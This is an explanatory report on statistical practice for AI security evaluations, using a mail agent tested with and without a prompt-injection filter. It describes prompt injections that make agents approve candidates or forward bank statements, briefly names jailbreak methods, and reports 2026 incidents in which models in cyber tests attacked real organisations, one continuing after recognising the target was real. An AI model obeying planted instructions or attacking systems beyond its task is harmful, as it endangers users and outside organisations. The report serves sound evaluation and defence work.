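# Pre-registration, Held-out Scenarios and Scenario-level Statistics in AI Security Evaluations

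## What is a security evaluation experiment, and how can its results mislead?

A security evaluation experiment is a test in which researchers attack an AI system under controlled conditions and count how often the attacks succeed. Developers run such experiments before they release a model, and outsiders use the results to compare models and defences. The results vary widely between systems, and Gray Swan, an AI security company, publishes a tracker of them. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (December 2026) reports that attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time.

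The difference between 2.3% and 94.3% is clear without statistics. Statistics are needed when a defence lowers the rate by only a few points, or when two models have similar rates, and the field's practices for these cases are still loose. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations as "only beginning to emerge".

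### The parts of an experiment

The system under test is the model together with whatever surrounds it in use, such as its standing instructions, tools and input filters. An attacker is the source of inputs meant to make the system do something its operator would forbid. It may be a person, a program or a fixed list of hostile texts. A defence is anything the evaluators add to prevent the attacker from succeeding.

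Two kinds of attack dominate the literature. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in data that the system reads while doing a legitimate task. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), a post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a CV with hidden text telling a recruiter's model to approve the candidate. The attack can work because a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, with no firm boundary between them.

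A jailbreak is an attempt to make a model comply with a harmful request it is meant to refuse. The attacker usually disguises the request, for instance by encoding it, or tells the model to begin its answer by agreeing.

After each try, a grader decides whether the attacker reached the goal. For *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents (models that can act through tools), reviewers read every transcript by hand. For *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a study of jailbreak defences, a classifier labelled the responses and three people checked a subset of its labels. Grading errors can make equally vulnerable systems look different. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) work through a case in which attackers truly succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the grader is right 80% of the time on each. The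 measured success rates are 46% and 60%, because the grader misses more successes on the first system and raises more false alarms on the second.

The attack success rate is the share of some unit in which the attacker reaches their goal, so it means little unless the evaluator names the unit. A developer's system card (its published report on a model's tests) can contain very different rates for the same model, as VentureBeat reported for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking and no safeguards, the success rate was 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% by the 200th attempt. In a constrained coding environment, 200 attempts produced no successes.

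### A mail agent with and without a defence

All the calculations that follow use one invented experiment. A company has built an agent that reads and answers a user's mail and can search and forward messages. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes the danger with an example in which a user asks an agent to deal with the overnight mail, one message contains text planted by an attacker, and the agent finds the user's bank statements and sends them to the attacker. The company now has a filter meant to stop this, and it tests the agent in two arms, one without the filter and one with it.

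The evaluators write 30 scenario families. A family is a group of scenarios that share a template or an idea, such as a fake invoice from a supplier. Each family has 3 scenarios, and each scenario fixes one task, one mailbox and one attacker goal. In one scenario the attacker uses a hostile message to request a bank statement, and in another a login code. Pairing a task with an attacker goal follows NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, where the basic unit is a legitimate task paired with a malicious one. Each scenario has 4 wordings, called prompt variants. Because a model's answers are partly random, the evaluators execute every variant 5 times, and each execution is called a run.

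Ten families form the development set, which the company may use freely to tune the filter. The other 20 form the held-out set, which nobody working on the filter should see until the filter is finished.

| | Development set | Held-out set |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario families | 10 | 20 |
| Scenarios | 30 | 60 |
| Prompt variants | 120 | 240 |
| Runs per arm | 600 | 1,200 |

Real experiments follow the same design. Anthropic tested its Chrome extension with and without safeguards. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone and 1.4% of the time with the improved safeguards.

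Suppose that on the held-out set the attacker succeeds in 360 of 1,200 runs without the filter (30%) and in 288 of 1,200 with it (24%). The company wants to know whether the 6-point gap is due to the filter or to luck. Four statistical ideas help answer this question. The figures given for them below all treat the 1,200 runs as independent, which is a common assumption but a bad one, as the report will show.

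A confidence interval is a range around a measured rate, computed by a method that would capture the true rate in a stated share of repeated experiments, usually 95%. For the arm without the filter, the textbook formula gives $0.30 \pm 1.96\sqrt{0.30 \times 0.70/1200}$, or 27.4% to 32.6%. Small samples give far wider ranges. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) reports a prompt-injection test with 24 samples in each condition, and one of its intervals runs from 31% to 69%. The width also depends on which true rate the evaluator wants to estimate. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) distinguishes performance on the items in a test from performance on the wider universe of similar items, for which intervals are larger. The company presumably cares about hostile mail in general, of which its 60 scenarios are a sample.

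A p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the defence had no effect. For the gap between 30% and 24%, it is about 0.001. People often misread this as the probability that the filter has no effect, but that probability also depends on how plausible it was before the experiment that the filter would work.

A false positive is a finding of an effect where there is none. Researchers commonly report an effect when the p-value falls below 0.05, so they accept false positives in 5% of experiments on useless defences. In the mail-agent experiment, a gap of about 3.7 points is enough to bring the p-value below 0.05.

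Statistical power is the probability that an experiment detects a real effect of a given size. If the filter truly lowers the rate from 30% to 24%, an experiment with 1,200 independent runs per arm has about a 91% chance of detecting the drop.

### Four ways to a wrong conclusion

So the company has measured a 6-point improvement with a p-value of 0.001. Its conclusion could still be wrong, even if everyone acted in good faith.

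The team may have chosen the outcome after seeing the results. It could count an attack as successful when the hostile message gets past the filter, when the agent completes the hostile task, or only when the agent also conceals this from the user. *AttackEval* (2026) counts an attack as successful once it reaches the model unfiltered, whatever the model then does, while a public Gray Swan competition required both the harmful action and its concealment. If the filter helps on only one of these outcomes, a team that picks that outcome afterwards can report an improvement even though all its numbers are accurate.

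The team may have tuned the filter on the test scenarios. An engineer looks at the held-out messages that got through, adjusts the filter until it blocks them, and measures again. Fewer messages now get through, but perhaps only because the filter recognises those particular ones. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) measured a related effect. Leaking 20% of the test data into a model's fine-tuning raised the model's F1 score (a measure of detection accuracy from 0 to 1) by about 0.08 to 0.11.

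Results can mislead if the analysis treats 1,200 runs as 1,200 independent observations. An agent that falls for a fake invoice once will probably fall for it again, so the 60 runs in a family tend to agree. If they agreed completely, the held-out set would contain only 20 independent observations per arm. The 30% would then mean 6 families out of 20, the interval would widen from about 2.6 points either way to about 20, and the power would drop below 10%. Real runs fall somewhere between full independence and full agreement, and statisticians express the resulting loss of information as a design effect. A large number of runs can also come from only a few scenarios. The 1,200 evaluations in *I Think, Therefore I Attack* come from two tasks. Anthropic's browser test had roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts per condition, but the attacker could make 100 attempts per environment, so the smallest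 total could come from as few as 22 environments.

A team may report only the best of many comparisons. Suppose it tests the filter separately in each of the 20 held-out families and announces the family where the filter did best. If the filter is useless and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 gives a p-value below 0.05 is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. The team can search through other choices too. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, simulated one experiment under 2,430 specifications, which differed in such things as the model family, the system prompt and the handling of outliers. The experiment measured anchoring, the effect of a previously mentioned number on a later estimate, and the results ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Security results may vary less than results on this psychological question, but a security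 team has much the same choices to make. A team is also searching in this way if it checks the p-value after every batch and stops when the result looks good.

### Exploratory and confirmatory work

In all four cases, the data influenced something that the calculation treats as fixed: the outcome, the filter, the number of facts or the choice of comparison. The third case is partly an arithmetic error and can happen even to a team that planned everything in advance. The other three come from confusing two kinds of research.

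In a confirmatory analysis, researchers test a hypothesis using a plan they fixed before seeing the data. In an exploratory analysis, they search the data for hypotheses worth testing. The 5% false-positive rate applies to a test chosen beforehand, not to one chosen because of the results. Vaccaro therefore wants researchers to declare which analyses are confirmatory and which are exploratory, and to judge the two by different standards of evidence, while remaining free to explore.

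In the mail-agent experiment, the 10 development families are for exploration. The team might notice there that the filter often misses instructions hidden in calendar invitations. This is still only a hypothesis, since the messages that suggested it cannot also test it independently, and new families could show it to be wrong. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of how test conditions affect measured safety, began with exploratory probes of 50 cases per condition. Its researchers drew hypotheses from these probes and registered them publicly before the confirmatory phase. They concede that this makes the confirmatory results less novel as predictions, which seems a reasonable tradeoff.

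In open-ended red teaming, people attack a system by any means they can think of and change course as they learn. This exploratory work is legitimate and necessary, and it naturally produces what Chouldechova and colleagues call an "existence proof". One successful attack shows that a failure is possible, regardless of how the attacker found it or how many attempts came before.

In a competition held by Gray Swan, 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 of the attempts succeeded, by Gray Swan's count. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports at least one success against every model, and that finding holds regardless of how the attempts were sampled. The overall success rate, about 3.2%, is much harder to interpret because it depends on how long participants persisted, which models they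 targeted and how often they resubmitted something that had already worked. Different prize rules could have changed the rate even if the models had stayed the same. *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement* explains that a successful attack shows a failure was reachable under the tested conditions but doesn't estimate how often ordinary users will encounter it, and that a failed search doesn't prove the failure unreachable.

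Without exploration, though, a confirmatory test may precisely measure the wrong attack. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that defences that let through few fixed attacks let through up to 50.0% of attacks once the attacker could adapt to them. NIST had earlier found the same problem when testing an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red teamers then developed new attacks, without a fixed script, on a random subset of the user tasks. The strongest of these succeeded 81% of the time on held-out tasks.

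## What counts as one independent observation?

Two observations are independent if knowing the result of one doesn't help predict the other. Runs of the same scenario rarely meet this condition. The 1,200 held-out runs in each arm of the mail-agent experiment come from only 60 scenarios in 20 families.

The experiment has a nested design in which each run belongs to one prompt variant, each variant to one scenario, and each scenario to one family. Runs of the same variant differ only in the model's random choices, variants of the same scenario also differ in wording, and scenarios in the same family also differ in the attacker's goal. The trick changes only between families, so the evaluators need results from other families to learn whether the agent resists other tricks.

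Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, expresses the limited value of repetition in a formula. Suppose an evaluator draws $n$ questions at random from a large pool and has the model answer each one $K$ times. The variance of the average score, which is the square of its standard error (the typical distance between an estimate and the true value), is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat{\mu}) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]/K}{n}$$

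Here $x$ is a question's long-run success rate, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the answers to one question. Asking each question more times shrinks only the second term. In Miller's example, the questions' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Compared with one answer per question, two lower the variance by a third and four by half, but no number of answers can lower it by more than two thirds.

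Setting the model's temperature to zero, so that it always picks its most likely next word, doesn't solve the problem either. In a true-or-false version of the example, the model would always get right a question it used to get right 60% of the time, and always get wrong a question it used to get right 40% of the time. This removes the randomness within questions but triples the variance between them.

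### The same error in psychology and ecology

In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark described a common mistake in language experiments, which he called the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. In a typical experiment, participants read two kinds of words, and the researchers measure whether one kind takes longer to read. Many researchers checked whether the difference would hold for other participants but treated the words as fixed, so they had no basis for a claim about other words. An evaluator makes the same mistake by running one hostile email 1,000 times and reporting the result as the success rate for hostile email in general.

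Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments to see how often different tests give false positives. Tests that allowed for variation among participants alone, or among words alone, could in extreme cases exceed the intended false-positive rate at least tenfold. If the intended rate is 5%, such a test would find a nonexistent effect in at least half of experiments. Tests that allowed for both kinds of variation became very conservative when the words hardly differed. In an example from seminar slides by Schuurman (2011), an effect that was significant across participants and marginal across items was no longer significant (p = 0.195) once the analysis covered both.

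Ecologists call a closely related error pseudoreplication. Suppose a researcher warms one pond, leaves another cool, and takes 50 water samples from each. The samples measure each pond precisely, but the comparison still rests on two ponds, which may have differed from the start. *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments* (Hurlbert, 1984) defined the error as testing for a treatment effect when the treatments have no replicates or the replicates aren't statistically independent. It examined 176 experimental studies and found the error in 27% of them. *Pseudoreplication Revisited* (Heffner, Butler and Reilly, 1996) counts 101 of those studies as having used statistical tests, and 48% of the 101 made the error.

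Hurlbert (1993), in *Dragging Statistical Malpractice into the Sunshine*, recalls three common forms of pseudoreplication: simple, temporal and sacrificial. The two ponds are a case of simple pseudoreplication. If the researcher returned to them every week and counted each visit as a new replicate, that would be temporal pseudoreplication. Sacrificial pseudoreplication is the most likely form in a security evaluation. It occurs when the experiment has real replicates, such as the 20 mail families, but the analyst pools all 1,200 runs without keeping track of which family each run came from.

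In *Pseudoreplication is a pseudoproblem*, Schank and Koehnle grant that the concept of pseudoreplication drew attention to important concerns about experimental design, but complain that it became a doctrine for accepting or rejecting manuscripts with very little critical analysis. Their complaint has some force here, because dependent runs are not a reason to discard an experiment. They carry less information than the same number of independent runs, and an evaluator can estimate how much less.

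### Intra-cluster correlation and the design effect

A cluster is a group of observations that depend on one another, here the 60 runs in a family. The intra-cluster correlation, written $\rho$, is the share of all variation in the outcomes that lies between clusters:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{variance between clusters}}{\text{variance between clusters} + \text{variance within clusters}}$$

$\rho$ is the correlation between the results of two runs from the same family. At $\rho = 0$, runs from the same family are no more alike than runs from different families, and at $\rho = 1$, all runs in a family have the same result.

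The effect on the margin of error follows from a little algebra. Let there be $k$ clusters with $m$ runs each, and let every run have variance $\sigma^2$. If the runs were independent, the variance of the sum of one cluster would be $m\sigma^2$. Since they aren't, each of the $m(m-1)$ ordered pairs of runs adds a covariance of $\rho\sigma^2$:

$$m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2 = m\sigma^2\,[1 + (m-1)\rho]$$

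The clusters are independent of one another, so the variance of the total is $k$ times this. Dividing by the squared number of runs, $(km)^2$, gives the variance of the average:

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{km}\,[1 + (m-1)\rho]$$

The first factor is the variance for independent runs. The factor in brackets is the design effect, the number by which clustering multiplies that variance. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent runs that would have been equally informative.

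If a stronger attack succeeds in 480 of the 1,200 runs, or 40%, the naive 95% margin of error is $1.96\sqrt{0.40 \times 0.60/1200}$, about 2.8 points. With 60 runs per family and $\rho = 0.3$, the design effect is $1 + 59 \times 0.3 = 18.7$. The effective sample size is therefore about 64 runs, and the margin grows by a factor of $\sqrt{18.7}$, to about 12 points. With clusters this large, even a small correlation widens the margin substantially.

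| $\rho$ | Design effect | Effective sample | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,200 | 2.8 |
| 0.05 | 3.95 | 304 | 5.5 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 174 | 7.3 |
| 0.3 | 18.7 | 64 | 12.0 |
| 1 | 60 | 20 | 21.5 |

More runs per family would barely increase the effective sample size, which approaches $k/\rho$ as $m$ grows. For 20 families and $\rho = 0.3$, that limit is about 67.

A $\rho$ of 0.3 seems plausible for attacks. At a success rate of 40%, it means that the families' own rates have a standard deviation of about 27 points, so one trick might work 10% of the time and another 70%. Outside security, Miller reports data for MGSM, a mathematics test with 250 school problems, each in ten languages. The translations resemble the prompt variants of a scenario. Miller found a standard error of 0.86 points when treating all 2,500 questions as independent and 1.62 points when allowing for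 the clusters, which gives a design effect of about 3.5 and a $\rho$ of about 0.28. For two reading tests with several questions per passage, the same calculation gives very roughly 0.1 (RACE-H) and 0.5 (DROP). Because these values vary so widely, the company would do better to estimate $\rho$ from its own development families than to borrow a value.

The formula with a single $\rho$ assumes clusters of equal size, but a few very large clusters add more uncertainty than their average size suggests (one reason the value for DROP is rough). It also assumes that any two runs in a family are equally alike, although runs of the same prompt surely resemble each other more than runs of different scenarios. The formula applies only to the rate in one arm. Comparing two arms on the same scenarios requires a different calculation, because some of the variation between families cancels out.

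A finer breakdown of the mail experiment shows what this last assumption hides. Suppose that 25% of the variation lies between families, 15% between the scenarios of a family, 2.5% between the wordings of a scenario and 57.5% between runs of the same prompt. The correlation is then 0.425 for two runs of the same prompt, 0.40 for two wordings of the same scenario and 0.25 for two scenarios in the same family. Averaged over all pairs in a family, it is 0.3 again. The variance of the measured rate, as a multiple of $\sigma^2$, is each share divided by the number of units at its level:

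$$\frac{0.25}{20} + \frac{0.15}{60} + \frac{0.025}{240} + \frac{0.575}{1200} \approx 0.0156$$

The families contribute 80% of this sum and the scenarios 16%. Although most of the variation in single outcomes is between runs, wordings and runs together contribute less than 4% because the experiment averages over so many of them. If the company ran every prompt 50 times instead of 5, the margin would shrink from 12.0 to 11.8 points. If it spread the same 1,200 runs over 40 families, with two wordings per scenario, the margin would be 8.6 points.

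### When a case belongs to two clusters

Some experiments are crossed rather than nested. One example is AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark in which an agent handles mail, bookings or payments. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, the guide to a public implementation, lists 40 user tasks and 14 injection tasks (the attacker's goals) in the office-work suite. Every user task is paired with every injection task, so the design is crossed and has 560 pairs. In one pair, the user wants to know who else is invited to a networking event, and the attacker wants a file deleted. This pair shares its user task with 13 others and its injection task with 39 others, so it belongs to two clusters at once. Clark's design was also crossed, because the participants all read the same words.

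The derivation works as before, except that there are two correlations to add up. Write $\rho_u$ for pairs that share only a user task and $\rho_a$ for pairs that share only an attacker goal. The design effect for the suite is

$$1 + 13\rho_u + 39\rho_a$$

If, for illustration, $\rho_u = 0.1$ and $\rho_a = 0.2$, the design effect is 10.1, and the 560 pairs are equivalent to about 55 independent ones. Most of the loss comes from the attacker goals, because there are only 14 of them. Adding more user tasks could never raise the effective sample size above $14/0.2 = 70$.

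AgentDojo's four original suites combine 96 user tasks and 35 injection tasks into 944 pairs. Inspect Evals reports an attack success rate of 31.4% ± 1.5% for GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The 1.5 points match the standard error for 944 independent pairs, which is too small for generalizing to other tasks because many pairs share a task. All the pairs also use the same style of attack, a message claiming to override earlier instructions with high priority, so the benchmark provides only one observation of attack style. The leaderboard figure for the same model and attack is 47.7%. This 16-point gap is too large to be explained by a sampling error of 1.5 points, and may arise because the two implementations run the agent differently and perhaps use different task versions.

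### The right unit depends on the claim

Whether to count runs, scenarios or families depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. NIST AI 800-3 distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which covers only the items in the test, from generalized accuracy, which covers the wider universe of similar items. For benchmark accuracy, a repeat of the test would use the same questions, so the only uncertainty comes from randomness in the model's answers, and more runs can make it as small as the evaluator wants. For generalized accuracy, a repeat would use new questions, so the choice of questions adds uncertainty too.

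Some pairs of models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, as NIST notes in its tests of 22 models. An average score doesn't show how much results vary between repeated answers to the same question and how much they vary between questions. A group of models scored roughly 83% on two sets of reasoning tasks, one about tables of data and one about formal fallacies. On the tables, the models were more consistent when answering the same question again, but their success varied more from question to question. NIST separated the two kinds of variation with mixed models, a type of regression that estimates variation at several levels.

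For the mail agent, the breakdown above yields a separate margin for each claim the company might make about its 40%.

| Claim about the success rate | What a repeat would draw afresh | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| On exactly these 240 prompts | Runs | 2.1 |
| On these 60 scenarios in any wording | Variants and runs | 2.3 |
| On any scenarios from these 20 families | Scenarios, variants and runs | 5.3 |
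| On hostile mail of similar kinds | Families and everything in them | 12.0 |

The naive margin of 2.8 points is too wide for a claim about these prompts or scenarios and far too narrow for a claim about hostile mail. An engineer checking whether last night's update broke the filter can reasonably use the first row, but a customer deciding whether to trust the filter needs the last row.

One objection to the last row is that nobody drew the 20 families at random. Employees thought them up, and there is no list of all possible mail attacks to draw from. Miller himself describes the wider population of questions as hypothetical and unseen. Psychologists raised a similar objection in the debate over Clark's critique. Raaijmakers (1999), in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, acknowledges the critique's profound effect on the field but sees misconceptions in how researchers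 applied it. In Schuurman's summary of the argument, researchers often match their items across conditions rather than sampling them randomly, and if they match them carefully, an analysis across participants is enough.

Matching means both arms are tested on the same 60 scenarios, so neither can look better because it drew easier ones. But matching doesn't show that the filter would work on other families. If the filter blocks every fake invoice and nothing else, its measured benefit depends on how many of the 20 families happen to involve invoices.

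Because the scenarios are not a random sample, a company can restrict its claim to the 60 it tested, but few readers care about only those. To say more, it has to assume that new families would differ from the old ones about as much as the old ones differ from each other. The 12 points are the uncertainty under that assumption. They are arguably a minimum, because the assumption doesn't cover attacks that nobody at the company imagined, and no formula corrects for them. Treating the runs as independent would still require this assumption, and would add the less believable one that families don't matter.

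### Ten attempts at one cyber range

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can carry out long cyberattacks on simulated networks called cyber ranges. In its range "The Last Ones", a model has to take over a corporate network in 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that an early checkpoint (a saved version) of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint succeeded in 6 of 10.

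The older checkpoint completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts and the newer one in 6, but these results can't establish that the model became twice as good at attacking networks, even on this one range. Each attempt started afresh, so the ten may well count as independent for this range, but ten is a small sample. An exact 95% interval runs from about 7% to 65% for the older checkpoint and from 26% to 88% for the newer one, and the p-value for the difference is about 0.37. The newer checkpoint may be better, and it also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", that the older one had failed.

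For a claim about corporate networks in general, the ten attempts are one observation. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) accordingly describes the range as "a single long-horizon cyber range task". The 32 steps aren't separate observations either, because they form a chain and a model that is stuck early never reaches the later ones. Testing more models doesn't add networks. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models, all on the same two ranges. With only one range, an evaluator can't estimate $\rho$, because there is no data on how much results vary from network to network.

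AISI's own conclusions are mostly careful about this. It took the first result as an existence proof that the model can attack at least some small, weakly defended networks once it has access. It also warned that the range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. A single scenario can also be hard to interpret. The early checkpoint failed on "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial system, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

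AISI had only two ranges, so it left them out when estimating how fast cyber capabilities are growing. It instead used a larger suite of short tasks and computed the uncertainty by resampling both tasks and runs, which accounts for runs being nested within tasks. Even in this suite, the estimates for long tasks depend on just six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more.

### One scenario or several incidents?

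The choice of unit became a public dispute in 2026, after models being tested broke into real companies' systems. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and later Google disclosed or confirmed such cases, all from evaluations by Irregular, a firm that tests models for AI developers. The models were supposed to attack fictional targets in a simulation, but the test environment unintentionally gave them internet access. OpenAI (2026) explained that in one test the fictional target had the same name as a real domain, and its model attacked the real website.

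Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* argues that the disclosures all concern one underlying issue, which "originated from a single evaluation scenario". It says they are "not materially separate incidents". Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, rejected this in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*: "A shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident".

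Irregular's count is also hard to reconcile with the one in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents in six runs, affecting three organisations, and says each incident involved a different fictional scenario. Four of the six runs affected the company whose name matched the fictional target. In another, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, and in the last, a model scanned about 9,000 targets before breaking into one. Irregular's post focuses on the shared name. Irregular may be using "scenario" more broadly, to mean something closer to a family or a whole test environment, but it doesn't say so.

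Each count suits a different claim. For the harm done, the unit is the organisation, so three victims count as three even though they share a common cause. Models attacked real systems by mistake in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500, but that rate depends heavily on how often Anthropic happened to run one scenario, which produced four of the six. Irregular has a point about whether breaches at several developers are independent signs that today's models attack strangers. Models from different companies that met the same colliding name and the same open connection were largely repeating one observation.

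The six runs are weakest as a comparison of models. Claude Opus 4.7 kept attacking after recognising that its target was real, Mythos 5 convinced itself again that it was in a simulation, and a newer internal model stopped. Anthropic finds this consistent with newer models behaving better, but cautions that the incidents were not a controlled experiment and that it would need more tests. Each model appeared in a different scenario, so the scenario could explain the difference just as well as the model. The four Opus 4.7 runs don't help, since they all come from the same scenario. To separate the two explanations, Anthropic would have to run every model in every scenario, this time without internet access.

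## What should be fixed before the first run, and how?

Researchers can register their plan to avoid choosing an outcome or a comparison after seeing the results. A registration, or pre-registration, is a dated document that sets out their hypotheses, methods and analysis before they collect data. Registration has long been required for clinical trials, and the American registry ClinicalTrials.gov holds more than half a million entries, as Vaccaro notes. *Safety Under Scaffolding* calls the practice "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation.

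For the mail agent, the company could write the following before anyone runs the held-out scenarios.

| Entry | The company's plan |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The filter lowers the attack success rate. A reduction of less than 5 points would not justify its cost. |
| Population | Hostile mail of the kinds found in the 20 held-out families (60 scenarios) |
| Arms | The same agent and model version, with filter 1.4 and without a filter; 1,200 runs per arm |
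| Primary endpoint | Share of runs in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal |
| Usefulness endpoint | Share of runs on harmless mail in which the agent completes the user's task; the filter may cost at most 3 points |
| Secondary endpoint | Share of runs in which the agent also conceals the action from the user |
| Grader | Script 2.0, which reads the log of the agent's actions; two people who don't know the arm decide unclear cases |
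| Invalid runs | Repeat a run once after a network failure. If it fails again, leave it out and report the number per arm. If the filter crashes, score what the agent did. |
| Refusals | On hostile mail, a failed attack; on harmless mail, an uncompleted task |
| Cheating | A task completed by a forbidden shortcut counts as uncompleted |
| Exclusions | Remove a scenario from both arms if its mailbox doesn't load; no other exclusions |
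| Analysis | Difference between the arms, with a 95% interval that treats families as the independent units; script attached |

Each entry settles a question that the company might answer differently once it knew the results.

### Hypotheses and margins

The hypothesis includes a direction and a smallest effect of interest, which is the smallest reduction that would make the filter worth using. The company sets this at 5 points because the filter costs money and slows the agent down. The measured reduction was 6 points, and even if all runs were independent, the 95% interval would be about 2.5 to 9.5 points. Because that interval includes reductions below 5 points, the company could claim that the filter helps, but not that it helps enough to be worth using.

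A filter that blocks every message or an agent that refuses every task would have an attack success rate of zero but be useless. The company therefore also runs the 60 tasks with an ordinary message in place of the hostile one, and counts how often the agent finishes the task.

Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, tested four open models serving customers in a simulated bank, under five versions of the surrounding software, called the harness. Huyut counted violations, where the agent did something the bank's rules forbid, separately from over-refusals, where it failed to do something it should have done. Violations fell from 9.6% to 6.4% of episodes when Huyut added a reviewer to one harness, a second copy of the model that checked each action and could block it. Huyut had predicted that the reviewer would also block legitimate requests, but over-refusals stayed almost the same,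 at 1.6% without it and 1.4% with it. The violation rate alone would not have shown whether the reviewer was more accurate or merely stricter.

The two endpoints call for different kinds of hypothesis. For security, the company wants to show superiority, meaning that the filter makes things better. For usefulness it needs only non-inferiority, meaning that the filter doesn't make things worse by more than a stated margin. Researchers who want to show that two arms are practically the same need a third kind, equivalence, which sets a margin in both directions. If $\delta$ is the true improvement and $\Delta$ the margin, the usual rules are:

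| Hypothesis | Claim | Condition for accepting it |
|---|---|---|
| Superiority | $\delta > 0$ | The whole 95% interval lies above 0 |
| Non-inferiority | $\delta > -\Delta$ | The whole 95% interval lies above $-\Delta$ |
| Equivalence | $-\Delta < \delta < \Delta$ | The whole 90% interval lies between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$ |

Equivalence uses a 90% interval because it combines two one-sided tests, one against each margin, and each has a 5% error rate.

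None of these is the same as failing to find a difference. Suppose the agent completes 90% of the harmless tasks without the filter and 89% with it. The loss isn't statistically significant (the p-value is about 0.4), but even with independent runs, the 95% interval allows a loss of up to about 3.5 points. That is beyond the 3-point margin, so the company hasn't shown non-inferiority.

A difference can also be statistically significant but too small to matter. *Safety Under Scaffolding* compared six models answering directly with the same models inside scaffolds (the software around a model). It registered an equivalence margin of 2 points, on the grounds that no smaller difference could plausibly affect a decision to deploy. The ReAct scaffold, in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools, lowered measured safety by 0.8 points (p = 0.017). The 90% interval, a drop of 0.3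 to 1.2 points, lies well inside the margin.

However, the margin applied to an average over four benchmarks. A scaffold in which a critic checks the first answer also passed the test, even though it lowered the score on a bias benchmark by 7.6 points and raised it on a truthfulness benchmark by 4.1. The mail company should decide beforehand whether its 3-point margin must hold on average or for each kind of task.

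It is easy to claim equivalence on too little evidence, as *HBEE* (Ferrel, 2026) shows. In its insider-threat simulation, a language model plays 100 employees, one of whom, the mole, is secretly stealing information. The defender's software ranks the employees by how suspicious they look. Ferrel registered the hypothesis that telling the mole to be cautious would change its rank by no more than 5 places. For each of two versions of the defender, Ferrel analysed all usable runs and then only those in which the mole had visibly behaved cautiously.

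The four average changes were +0.7, −1.2, −4.6 and −6.0 places. Ferrel counts the first three as support for equivalence, but none of them qualifies under the rule in the table. The narrowest of the four 95% intervals runs from about −16 to +6, and a 90% interval would still extend far past −5. Ferrel's rule required only that the average fall within the margin and that a significance test find no difference, which is easy to satisfy with 8 to 20 pairs of runs. Registration stopped Ferrel from widening the margin afterwards, but the rule still ignored the uncertainty in the averages. The experiment was also not very demanding, because one version of the defender ranked even the careless mole around 51st of 100, no better than chance.

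Registering the predicted direction was more useful. Ferrel predicted that colleagues would suspect the mole more than a random innocent employee, but they suspected it less. Because the prediction was registered, readers can see that this result was not expected all along. The finding is only weak evidence about cautious moles, since half the moles in the comparison were not instructed to be cautious.

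### Scenarios, arms and endpoints

The entry on population fixes the claim and therefore the unit of analysis. Because the company registered a claim about hostile mail in general, it can't switch to the narrower interval for its 240 prompts if the wider one is disappointing.

The arms should differ only in the filter. The model, its standing instructions, its tools and the attack budget (the resources the attacker may use on each scenario) must be the same. In Huyut's bank, one model decided correctly in 93.6% of cases when the reviewer checked its actions, the best result of the four models. When it had to search for the bank's rules instead of having them in its instructions, its score fell to 82.1%, the worst of the four. The evidence that harnesses affect models differently was only suggestive (p = 0.07), but a gap of 11.5 points within one model is larger than the effect the mail company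 hopes to find. If someone improved the agent's instructions while installing the filter, the company couldn't tell which change had helped.

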